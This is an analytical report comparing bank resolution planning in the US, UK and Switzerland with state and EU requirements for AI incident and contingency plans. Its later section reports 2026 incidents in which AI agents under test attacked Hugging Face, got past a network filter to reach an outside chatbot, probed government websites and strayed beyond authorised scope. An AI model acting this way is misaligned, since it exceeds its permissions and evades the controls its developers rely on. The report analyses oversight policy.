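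Since the Bank of England would be in charge, it mainly needs to know whether each bank could support it. Its Resolvability Assessment Framework sets three outcomes that a bank must be able to achieve:

- It has enough financial resources for a resolution, and can value its assets and forecast its cash needs.
- It can keep doing business while the authorities restructure it.
- It can coordinate its own staff and communicate with the authorities and markets.

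Banks with at least £50 billion in retail deposits must assess themselves against these outcomes, report to their supervisor and publish a summary. The Bank of England then publishes its own assessment of each bank. Each bank must also make a senior manager personally responsible for its self-assessment, so the framework doesn't rely on publicity alone.

The Bank of England grades problems with a bank's readiness for resolution instead of giving the bank a pass or fail. The grades run from an "area for further enhancement" through a shortcoming and a deficiency to a "substantive impediment", a formal legal finding that allows the Bank of England to order a bank to remove the obstacle. The American agencies, by contrast, can reject a plan as a whole.

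### What the Bank of England found in 2022 and 2024

The Bank of England published the first results in *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022), which concluded that a major British bank could enter resolution safely, with investors first in line to bear the costs. It found shortcomings at three of the eight banks (HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered) but no deficiencies. Lloyds and HSBC had trouble producing the liquidity analysis that a resolution would require. HSBC also had weak plans for restructuring its businesses and no central record of some of its less important links to payment and settlement systems.

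The Bank of England based these findings on the banks' own evidence. It reviewed documents and did not test any capabilities directly. It also warned that some banks had checked their own work more carefully than others, which made the results harder to compare.

The second round involved more testing, mostly of the banks' financial preparations. In late 2023 each bank had 24 hours to produce a 180-day liquidity forecast in which it failed on day 90. On another date it had to repeat the exercise with the failure on day 65. The banks also had three business days to assemble the documents that an outside valuer would need to start work. The liquidity test resembles the American fast run, but the British banks chose the scenario themselves, which made it easier.

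The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024) found that only one bank still had a shortcoming. Wise (2024), writing for the Press Association, identified it as Standard Chartered, which had not shown that it could carry out its restructuring plans. The Bank of England found no significant gaps left in how the banks forecast their funding needs, which had needed more work than most areas in 2022. The drop from three banks with shortcomings to one is stronger evidence of improvement because the tests of financial preparations had become harder.

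The examiners found other problems by looking more closely. Some banks could not promptly identify which assets they could legally pledge for emergency loans. Few had tested how changing several assumptions at once would affect their valuations. Directors had been little involved at a minority of banks, and the examiners found isolated cases of unfamiliarity with basic ideas about resolution.

At some banks, internal auditors had found only fairly minor problems, but the Bank of England then found more serious ones in its own tests. The American agencies relied partly on internal auditors when they accepted Citigroup's repairs to its derivatives models in 2026. The British experience suggests that if the agencies had retested the models themselves, they might have found something the auditors missed.

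In 2024 the Bank of England postponed the third round by a year, to 2026–27, so that it and the banks could prepare for deeper tests. That round will concentrate on restructuring and keeping services running, which the Bank examined less thoroughly in 2024.

### What publication can take credit for

The public assessments probably helped to improve the banks' forecasts and records, but it is less clear how much the publicity itself contributed. Lloyds started to fix its liquidity analysis after the assessment but before the 2022 findings were published. It may have wanted to limit the embarrassment, or it may have been responding to private criticism from its supervisors.

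The Bank of England says its findings for different banks cannot be compared directly, because they depend on each bank's business and strategy. This weakens the pressure from investors, who have less reason to charge the least prepared bank more interest if they cannot rank the banks.

Some smaller banks must achieve the same three outcomes but fall below the £50 billion threshold for publishing an assessment. If the larger banks fixed similar faults faster, that would suggest publicity matters, although supervisors also watch larger banks more closely.

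Other rules explain some of the progress that the 2022 report describes. The eight banks reported more than £500 billion of resources to absorb losses, but the Bank of England sets a binding minimum for these, much as the TLAC rule does in the United States. The framework also can't account for cash placed in subsidiaries, because it tests whether a bank can forecast its liquidity needs in a resolution but doesn't require it to hold extra liquidity to meet them. The American agencies expect banks to hold resources that match their estimates, so American planning could affect balance sheets more directly.

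### The ring-fencing law

The largest structural change at British banks came from a different law, the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which required the biggest ones to separate the accounts of households and small businesses from investment banking. A ring-fenced bank holds these accounts. It is a separate company with its own board and capital, and the law restricts its dealings with the rest of the group. When the rules took effect on 1 January 2019, they covered groups with more than £25 billion of these core deposits. The government later raised the threshold to £35 billion.

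Barclays moved its British retail business into Barclays Bank UK in April 2018, and HSBC UK opened that July. Both banks had to transfer millions of customers between legal entities. Neither had much choice about the basic structure, so the law almost certainly caused the change.

The resolvability framework came later, and banks submitted their first self-assessments under it in October 2021, almost three years after the ring-fencing deadline. The 2022 report mentions ring-fencing as one of the ways banks had become easier to restructure, which could lead a reader to credit the framework with it. The Bank of England did not check compliance with ring-fencing in either round.

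Ring-fencing also shows that putting a retail bank in a separate company guarantees little. Under single point of entry, the retail bank and the investment bank are both supposed to stay open, so the strategy doesn't depend on their separation. The separation matters more if the strategy fails, or if the authorities later want to sell one bank and close the other. Even then, the retail bank would need operational continuity, which the Bank of England also assesses.

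### Comparing the four kinds of pressure

Swiss law requires the emergency plan but, unlike the British ring-fencing rules, it specifies a result and lets each bank choose the structure. The table therefore shows the two requirements separately.

| Pressure | What changed | How fast | How sure the link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: Swiss capital rebates | Crisis forecasts, valuations and access to payment systems | Both banks reached the maximum by 2022, after assessments began in 2016 | Moderate for capabilities, weak for structure |
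| Publication: British assessments | Liquidity forecasts, records and testing | Banks with shortcomings fell from three to one in two years | Moderate, because private supervision continued alongside |
| Command to achieve a result: Swiss emergency plan | Separate Swiss banks | In place by 2016, three years before the deadline | Fairly strong |
| Command to adopt a structure: British ring-fencing | Separate retail banks | About five years from the Act to the deadline | Very strong |
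| Threat of rejection: American plans | Faults in the plans and some of the arrangements behind them | Months, once sanctions were close | Strong for the plans, weaker for structure |

Legal commands have the clearest record of changing banks' structure, but they suit only requirements that lawmakers can define in advance. Parliament could order a bank to put current accounts in a separate company, but it could hardly have ordered one to forecast its cash needs well, because someone has to test the quality of a forecast. Publication and rewards worked better for capabilities like forecasting, mainly because they came with regular assessments by a supervisor who could ask for more each time.

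The American agencies can threaten to reject a plan over either a bank's structure or its models. This threat also worked fastest, as when Wells Fargo corrected its plan about four months after the agencies imposed sanctions. But its effect depends on whether the agencies are willing to reject plans. Ring-fencing binds a bank until the law changes, even if its supervisors lose interest.

These comparisons involve few banks, and the pressures on them overlapped. UBS, for example, faced a command, a possible reward and American rules within about two years. How fast banks changed also depended on the size of the task, because moving millions of customers to a new bank takes longer than rewriting a set of criteria. So the five years for ring-fencing don't show that commands work slowly.

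A reward also stops working once a bank has earned all of it, so the rebates gave the two Swiss banks no reason to improve further after both had reached the maximum. In January 2023 Switzerland replaced the scheme with an annual assessment under which FINMA may raise a bank's capital or liquidity requirements if the bank misses a deadline for removing an obstacle.

The Swiss government now also proposes a stricter rule, which would require UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with its own highest-quality capital so that losses abroad would do less damage to the Swiss parent. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee voted to require 90 francs of this capital for every 100 francs invested in those subsidiaries, about twice the current level, according to Hirt (2026), in *Finanzmarktaufsicht*. That would give UBS a continuing reason to keep them small, which the rebates never did.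 UBS strongly opposes the plan because it expects to become less competitive with foreign banks. The larger chamber of parliament could make a final decision in December.

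## How to weigh the plans' length and cost against their use

The banks and the agencies have put a great deal of work into resolution planning. Critics say much of that work went into documents too long to use in a crisis. Little is public about the plans' length, but more is known about what the early ones cost and what banks thought they gained.

### How long the plans are

Outsiders can't count the pages of a full plan because most of it is confidential, so there is little evidence for the common claim that one runs to thousands or even tens of thousands of pages. Gould calls the holding-company plans "voluminous" and complains of "interminable appendices and supplements", but he gives no page count. Hill complains about long narratives, but in the bank-level plans.

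The public sections are much shorter, reportedly 30 to 102 pages in 2015. Even the longest would be about 1% of a 10,000-page plan, so someone who has read only the public section can't tell whether the rest is padding.

The work of reviewing the plans gives a better idea of their bulk. According to GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016), an audit of the first rounds of holding-company plans, the agencies took nine months on average to review the plans and send joint feedback. Federal Reserve officials blamed this partly on the plans' complexity. The Federal Reserve assigned 144 staff to the plans that the 11 largest American and foreign filers submitted in 2015, about 13 per plan.

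Length alone is a poor guide to a plan's usefulness, which depends more on which of its pages someone would need in a crisis. A list of every supplier contract might fill a thousand pages and still help someone who needs to find one contract quickly, as long as it is searchable and up to date. Forty pages on how the bank would fail in an imagined recession may be worthless if the bank fails for another reason.

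### Who read the public sections

GAO asked nine academics and credit rating agencies about the plans' public sections from 2012 to 2014. Nearly all said they learned little from them, because the information was limited or already available. GAO also cites a 2013 study by Carmassi and Herring, who found that the first public sections did not help investors put pressure on banks, and that some did not even improve public understanding of the bank.

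The agencies responded in February 2015 by telling the largest filers to publish more about each material entity, how they would resolve it, and what would remain of the group afterwards. Most of the people GAO contacted again thought the new versions were better, but they still wanted a consolidated balance sheet and a common format so they could compare banks.

Better public sections did not bring many more readers. One large filer prepared for extra questions from shareholders after its 2015 plan came out, but received no more than before. GAO also read transcripts of investor conferences that five large filers held between August 2014 and June 2015. The companies generally did not mention their plans in presentations, and only three analysts asked about their progress on the plans.

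With so few readers, the rise in funding costs that Cetorelli and Traina found is unlikely to reflect anything investors read in the plans.

### How GAO collected the costs

The same audit has the best public figures on cost. GAO interviewed 25 companies, 18% of those that had to file. Ten were among the 18 larger filers, which generally had at least $100 billion of assets outside their insured banks ("nonbank assets"). The other 15 were among the 120 smaller filers.

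GAO chose ten of the smaller companies at random and replaced two that declined. It then added four it had already interviewed and one that had asked to take part. It warns that the answers can't be generalized to all filers. Each company also used its own method to estimate its costs.

| | Larger filers | Smaller filers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that estimated their costs | 9 of 10 | 13 of 15 |
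| Cost | $500,000 to $105 million per plan, 2012–15 | $15,000 to about $6 million for the first plan |
| Outside advisers | $500,000 to $25 million a year | $15,000 to $3.5 million for the first plan |
| Hours worked | 55,000 to about 1 million a year | Under 1,000 to over 10,000 per plan |

Among the larger filers, the highest reported cost is 210 times the lowest, but most of that gap may come from what each company counted. The company with the lowest cost counted only fees to outside advisers, while the one with the highest also counted its own staff and projects to improve its systems.

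A million hours a year is the work of 500 full-time employees, at 2,000 hours each. The larger filers' dedicated planning teams had between 3 and 30 people, and even a team of 30 would supply only 60,000 hours. The rest would have to come from business managers, lawyers, treasury staff and technologists who worked on the plan part-time. Several companies told GAO that hundreds of their employees worked on it this way. At least one company also counted hours spent on plans for other countries, so its total includes work that the American requirement did not cause.

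The agencies spent far less. The FDIC's payroll costs for resolution planning were $3.2 million in 2012, $3.3 million in 2013 and $4.2 million in 2014, the last of which is 4% of the highest estimate for a single company's plan. Its travel spending fell from $827,000 in 2012 to $10,000 by 2014. It also paid a consulting firm about $278,000 to explain the obstacles Lehman had faced in bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve did not track its costs, so there is no total for both agencies.

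All these figures are more than ten years old. They predate the detailed guidance of April 2016 and the derivatives tests, which probably raised costs, and the move to less frequent filing, which probably lowered them.

### Whether the cost was high

Nearly all the larger filers told GAO that resolution planning cost them about as much as other major post-crisis rules, or less. They compared it with the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, international capital standards and the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. One of the largest filers put the cost at about 2% of its budget for new initiatives. Half of the larger filers worried that planning might make them less competitive, though most had not yet seen a clear effect on their business.

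A rough calculation shows how much good planning would have to do to justify such costs. Suppose each of the eight G-SIBs spent $105 million every year, the highest figure anyone gave GAO, for a total of $840 million. Suppose also that one of them would fail every 50 years, and that a disorderly failure would do $500 billion of damage, or $10 billion a year on average. Planning would pay for itself if it reduced the expected damage by

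$840 million ÷ $10 billion ≈ 8%.

The calculation leaves out less visible costs, such as the income banks lose by keeping cash idle in their subsidiaries and any rise in their funding costs. Even if planning as a whole has a low break-even point, each new filing may not be worth its cost, because a bank's seventh plan may reveal far less than its first.

### What the larger and smaller filers gained

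Nearly all of the ten larger filers told GAO that work on their plans had improved some part of their business. One said that examining its contracts to see how trouble in one company might spread to others had helped its risk management. Another said it had improved its data systems and now understood its subsidiaries better. Others said they could see more clearly how much cash they needed during the day.

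Most of the 15 smaller filers reported few benefits or none. Several said their structure was so simple that they had made no important changes. One that was allowed to file a reduced plan called it just another report. Four did see benefits, including one that became more efficient after it started to focus on its legal entities.

The difference makes sense given how the groups are structured. GAO found that the median larger American bank group had 1,496 legal entities, with foreign ones in 50 countries. The median smaller group had 82, with foreign ones in six. A group with 82 entities probably already knew most of what a plan would contain about them.

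Banks had good reason to complain to government auditors about the planning requirement, so the benefits they acknowledged are more believable. But some banks said planning had only sped up or expanded projects they had already begun, so it accounts for only part of what those projects achieved.

The banks' claims that they had become easier to resolve deserve less trust. In 2015 the largest filers generally wrote that their plans would work without wide disruption or public money, but the agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight American G-SIBs the same month GAO published its audit.

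### When a compliance cost is also an improvement

Nearly all the smaller filers that gave estimates said later plans cost less than the first, because they relied less on outside advisers. Most of the larger filers said their costs were still rising, partly because of projects to improve what they could do in a resolution. One had spent about $50 million on such projects and expected the cost to triple within two or three years.

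These projects included systems for locating the bank's collateral and producing data for each material entity. At least 10 of the 11 largest filers reported such work in their 2015 plans. At least 10 also reported steps to keep shared services running, such as plans for retaining key staff or moving critical systems into separate service companies.

A bank's total spending on resolution planning includes both changes to its capabilities or structure and rewrites of the plan's narrative. The rewrites change only the document. Critics who cite the total as the cost of paperwork therefore overstate that cost, and defenders who credit planning with the new systems should also count what those systems cost. FDIC officials told GAO that companies should have had some of these systems before the 2008 crisis. If so, part of the spending paid for overdue improvements.

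### Whether preparing the plan matters more than the text

Many defenders of resolution planning agree with the critics about the documents. About half of the larger filers and outside experts GAO interviewed did not expect a failing company to use its plan as a playbook. Yet most of them thought the planning process had left companies better prepared, or could reduce the risk to the financial system.

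One bankruptcy lawyer said planning had forced companies to think thoroughly, for the first time, about how they would go through a resolution. Another considered the written plan less useful than the planning process, since the actual cause of failure could differ from the one in the plan. A consultant said the value lay in the operational abilities that companies developed. Officials at one of the largest filers had found planning useful but thought the plan itself would probably be unusable in a failure.

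Lawyers and consultants earn fees from resolution planning. Gould, who was once part of what he calls the "resolution planning industry", says it includes advisers and whole divisions at banks and regulators whose jobs depend on the work. This is a reason to discount the advisers' praise, but not their doubts about the written plans, which go against their own interest.

A more serious weakness is that people can defend almost any useless document as a good exercise. The argument therefore needs a test that preparation could fail, such as the derivatives test that Citigroup failed, which showed that preparing for one scenario had not made the bank ready for another.

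If a plan is useful mainly for the preparation it requires, it needs to be only long enough to make the bank do the work and let someone check it. Some text is still necessary, because without a deadline and an examiner waiting for the result, a bank's managers could easily postpone the work for years. But it is hard to justify hundreds of pages that nobody tests on these grounds.

The agencies also use the plans while banks are healthy. FDIC officials told GAO that the plans had helped them prepare to use the Orderly Liquidation Authority, because they would face many of the same obstacles there. The Federal Reserve based a yearly review of large firms' preparedness on the changes it had requested from banks in 2014. So even if no director opens a plan in an emergency, an official may already have learned something from it. Much of this value comes from the plans' facts about the banks,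 and less from their predictions of how a resolution would go.

### How often banks should file

Gould wants holding companies to file once every five to ten years and update only what has changed. He argues that another submission probably adds little to what the agencies already know. Congress requires the companies to file "periodically", so the agencies can choose a longer interval. When Gould abstained from the FDIC's May 2026 vote on the feedback letters, he called the process "seriously flawed", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026).

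The early annual schedule did waste work. The agencies took nine months to respond, and a company could need three more to get its board's approval for the next plan. That used up the whole year before anyone had revised anything. Some companies had to submit their 2014 plans before they received comments on the previous ones. Federal Reserve officials thought that companies should ideally have six months to act on feedback. If these steps follow one another, the cycle takes

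9 + 6 + 3 = 18 months.

GAO recommended a filing every two years, or at least six months between feedback and the next deadline. The agencies agreed and gave the largest filers an extra year before their next plans, as GAO later recorded. This supports the two-year cycle that the G-SIBs now follow, but not a wait of five or ten years. The case for a longer wait depends on whether repeated filings still reveal anything.

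The agencies were still finding problems in 2023, when all four shortcomings they identified concerned derivatives models. On a ten-year cycle, a bank that filed in 2015 would not have had to file again until 2025. But examiners found these problems by making banks run their models, which does not require a new written narrative. Banks could therefore file less often while the agencies tested them at least as often.

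Gould would probably not accept all of that bargain. He objects to the FDIC testing banks that it doesn't primarily supervise, and he wants the agencies to give the estimates of capital and liquidity needed in resolution a sounder basis or abolish them. Banks have hired him to check the models behind these estimates, and he says the models depend heavily on assumptions and lack the rigour of other financial models. He may be right, but before a bank files for bankruptcy, its board would still need some estimate of how much cash its subsidiaries require.

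Gould's complaint about how the agencies set their demands has more support. He says that they failed the 2015 plans on expectations they had never published. The agencies had told banks in August 2014 to simplify their structures, keep shared services running and improve their data. But when GAO did its audit, they had not disclosed how they decided whether a plan was credible. They published that framework in April 2016, along with the rejections. A bank could therefore have known roughly what the agencies wanted without knowing how much would be enough.

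Gould proposes either withdrawing guidance that works as a binding requirement or turning it into a formal rule. A formal rule would give banks a chance to comment first and make the requirements harder to drop quietly. It would also be slower to change when examiners find a new problem.

### What the FDIC would cut from bank-level plans

The FDIC is already moving away from long narratives in the bank-level plans. On 9 June 2026 Hill said that the agency should concentrate on operational information it would need to manage a failure (Orrick, 2026). On 25 June the FDIC's board approved a proposal along these lines. It would remove more than half of the content requirements, including most of the analysis of strategy and of how the bank's failure would affect others, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (*FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*).

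The FDIC sells or closes a failed bank itself, so it has less use for the bank's opinion on how to do that than for an accurate list of the bank's systems, key staff and suppliers. The case for cutting strategy from the plans is much weaker for holding companies, whose own managers would carry out the plans.

The proposal would also raise the filing threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which would release 16 of the 48 banks now covered. Those 16 are a third of the banks but hold a much smaller share of the assets. Each has less than $100 billion, so together they have less than $1.6 trillion, and JPMorgan Chase's main bank alone has more than that. The FDIC would adjust the threshold over time, beginning in October 2030.

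Most of the smaller filers told GAO they saw little benefit in their holding-company plans, which lends some support to the higher threshold. Most of the outside experts also thought the failure of one such company wouldn't threaten the financial system. But bank-level plans are meant to help the FDIC handle a particular bank's failure cheaply, and a bank doesn't have to be systemically important to cost the insurance fund billions. Federal Reserve officials also warned that smaller companies could pose a wider risk if many in one region got into trouble at once.

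Under a perhaps less noticed part of the FDIC's proposal, the agency would stop judging whether a bank-level plan is credible and would give up the enforcement powers tied to that judgement, according to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions FDIC Proposal Reg Alert* (2026). It would check only that the bank had complied with the requirements in all material respects. All covered banks would file every three years, with no updates in between.

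This change is reasonable if the filing is mainly a set of facts, because a list of suppliers is either accurate or not. But it would also remove the threat of rejection, which worked well for the holding-company plans. A complete filing could still describe a bank that the FDIC would struggle to sell. The voluntary data-room test might reveal the problem, but only at banks that chose to take it.

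### What the 2023 failures say about bank-level plans

The American bank failures of 2023 are evidence about bank-level plans only. Gould notes that these plans did not prevent heavy losses to the insurance fund when Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed. He also cites the FDIC's inspector general, who concluded in December 2024 that the agency had not been prepared enough to handle large regional banks consistently well. Yet the inspector general also wanted the FDIC to improve the bank-level plans, and blamed their weakness partly on a pause in filing from 2018 to 2021 and on too few staff to review them. The failures therefore show that the system did not work as it was then run, but they do not show whether better plans would have helped. The two banks each had roughly $200 billion in assets, and banks of that size would still have to file under the proposed threshold.

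Gould claims more broadly that planning may have made the FDIC worse at its job. He cites Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, who estimates that resolving failed banks cost at least $45 billion more over fifteen years than it should have, and attributes $41 billion of that to new inefficiencies in the process. But costs began to rise with the financial crisis, several years before the first bank-level plans, and most of the banks that failed in that period were far too small to file one. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that plans raised costs, though it is a good reason to examine how the FDIC sells banks.

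The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has called for more disclosure about what the FDIC did after the 2023 bank failures. Gould cites it among those in the industry who share his concerns. The institute's members pay for the plans and would gain from lighter requirements, but the request is sound whatever its motives. Without a full public account, nobody outside the FDIC can tell which parts of a plan its staff opened, or what they looked for and couldn't find. That information would be the most direct evidence of which requirements to keep.

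### Where the proposal stands

The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026). Bautzer's *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (2026) reported that some welcomed the cuts while others still had concerns. By autumn the FDIC had not issued a final rule.

The requirements have already shrunk for some banks. In April 2025 the FDIC waived requirements for content it considered speculative or of little value. At the end of that year it told the G-SIBs' bank subsidiaries to send a short interim supplement in place of the full plans due by July 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal. Some smaller banks that had to file by October 2026 can now wait for the final rule. If that rule raises the threshold as proposed, those with less than $100 billion in assets will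 never have to make that filing.

The law firm Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) notes that the FDIC had expanded the same requirements only after the 2023 failures. Such reversals add to the cost, because a bank that hires staff and builds systems for one version of the rule may no longer need them two years later. A bank that expects another reversal also has reason to delay any investment it can't undo.

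The agencies have not proposed similar cuts to the holding-company plans. Gould called the June proposals "initial but important steps" towards wider reform, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*. But although the FDIC can change the bank-level rule by itself, the Federal Reserve would have to agree to any change to the holding-company rule, which the two agencies share. Abolishing the holding-company plans would take an act of Congress.

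## What the banking record predicts for required AI contingency plans

An AI contingency plan is a developer's plan for responding to a serious incident, which may mean pausing, restricting or withdrawing a model. Three American states now require the companies that build the most powerful models to describe how they would respond to an incident. None requires them to pause or withdraw a model, or to show that they could. These developers are in much the same position as American banks in 2012, which were legally required to write plans but had little idea what a good one had to achieve.

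### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with mostly the same wording. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

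The framework must cover ten topics, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The three laws contain almost nothing else about what a response must involve. Their other provisions on incidents concern how quickly the developer must report them.

Under California's SB 53, the developer describes how it "approaches" each topic, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. The developer must report an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

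Few events count as critical safety incidents. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. The other qualifying events are actual catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer could therefore have a serious near miss that it does not have to report.

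New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to describe their procedures "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office can make rules and may ask for more information after an incident.

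A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is less like a licence than it sounds. The act doesn't expressly allow the office to reject a developer's framework for poor quality.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has substantially the same core requirements as the laws in the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But from 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements and assesses its internal controls in detail. Neither the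 developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

If a developer's framework includes a withdrawal procedure, an auditor could ask for proof that it works. But the developer decides how much to promise. All three states penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, so if a developer promises to withdraw a dangerous model within four hours and takes five, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Taking five hours would probably not break a promise to act "promptly". The laws therefore give developers a reason to be vague about how fast they would withdraw a model, which a regulator would want to know.

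The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York allows $3 million for repeat violations, as did the Senate-passed version of the Illinois bill. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

### The European code and California's vetoed shutdown duty

The European Union goes further on withdrawal. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that developers who follow the code are complying with the act.

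The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatory must reduce them before going ahead, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. Signatories therefore commit to a result, but they write their own criteria for acceptable risk and do not have to prove in advance how fast they could withdraw a model.

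The code's reporting rules are more specific. Developers have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, and must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The reports must include the root cause and the corrective actions. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting an incident open, so developers have some say in when the reporting period begins.

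Europe's penalties are much heavier than the American ones. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists a compulsory recall of the model and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $10 billion of revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million.

California's SB 1047 was the only one of these texts to require a capability. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The bill would have required developers to write and implement comprehensive safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Before training a covered model, a developer would also have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the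 model under the developer's control.

| Text | Responding to an incident | Pausing or withdrawing a model | What the developer must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Describe the approach, report within 15 days | No duty | A document |
| New York RAISE Act | Describe it in detail, report within 72 hours | No duty | A document |
| Illinois SB 315 | Describe the approach, report within 72 hours | No duty | A document and, from 2028, an independent audit |
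| EU code (voluntary) | Report within 2 to 15 days, with causes and corrective actions | Restrict, withdraw or recall if necessary to keep risks acceptable | Documents and a promised result |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Write and follow a safety protocol | Be able to shut down fully | A document and a capability |

None of them requires a developer to change its systems so that a model is easier to withdraw, whereas ring-fencing made British banks move retail customers into a separate company.

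### What developers did in 2026 without a duty to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in the summer of 2026, though none of the state laws required it. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. (Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.) OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

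Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had taken similar steps, halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. An agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, so OpenAI ended that run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked the wider pause to other incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

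These pauses are better evidence than any plan, because they were real and the companies lost time to them in a very competitive business. By the standard applied to banks, both developers have shown that they can stop training. If a law later requires them to write a procedure for pausing training, the law shouldn't get credit for an ability they already had in August 2026.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about withdrawal. No customers depend on a training run or an unreleased model. As reported, none of these steps withdrew a widely used model. The developers also chose the scope of each pause and when to end it, much as banks chose the scenarios in their own tests.

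Detection was slower than the pause. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The legal deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired ten days after the attack ended, and California's 15-day limit would have expired 22 days after. It is also unclear whether the attack met the definition of a critical safety incident. Unless someone had been hurt or losses had reached catastrophic scale, it would have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

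Anthropic's conduct also shows that a company's written promises can be a poor guide to what it does. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Six months later it had paused some of its riskier work anyway, so someone who read only the policy would have expected less caution than Anthropic showed. Another company might keep such a pledge in its policy and ignore it.

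### A duty to withdraw a model, written as a plan and as a drill

The difference between a plan and a capability is easiest to see when a widely used model is withdrawn, a case the 2026 pauses did not test. The figures and legal wording in this example are invented.

A developer's most popular model answers 40 million requests an hour. Of these, 70% come through the developer's own apps and direct connections, 20% come through two cloud companies that resell access, and 10% go to copies that large customers run on their own machines. Hospitals, emergency services and other essential users send 8 million of the 40 million.

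Suppose first that the law reads: "The developer shall describe how it would withdraw a model after a critical safety incident." The developer writes three pages saying that a committee of senior managers will decide, engineers will switch off access, and customers will move to the previous model. The developer may sincerely intend all of this. An examiner can check that the pages exist and that the committee has members.

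Now suppose the law reads: "Within four hours of an unannounced order, the developer shall show that it can stop 99% of requests to the model. Within one hour, a substitute shall be answering all essential users." The developer could test this without cutting off real hospitals by opening test accounts on every route, trying to shut them off, and replaying a copy of an hour's traffic to the older model.

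| Route to the model | Share of requests | Time to stop it in the drill | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own apps and direct connections | 70% | 20 minutes | Finding two people with authority |
| Cloud resellers | 20% | 9 hours | Contracts require a day's notice |
| Customers' own copies | 10% | Not stopped | No means of disabling them remotely |

After four hours the developer has stopped 70% of requests, so it fails. Its plan was accurate only for the route its engineers control. To pass, it has to renegotiate its contracts with the resellers and give customers copies that stop working unless the developer keeps renewing permission to use them. Banks had to make similar changes to supplier and derivatives contracts, which also had to work when the other party would rather not follow them.

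The substitute causes a different problem. The developer keeps enough spare computers for the older model to answer 10 million requests an hour. As it stops the newer model, it can reload those computers with the older one, which adds capacity for 6 million requests an hour with each hour that passes. After t hours, the older model can handle

10 + 6t million requests an hour.

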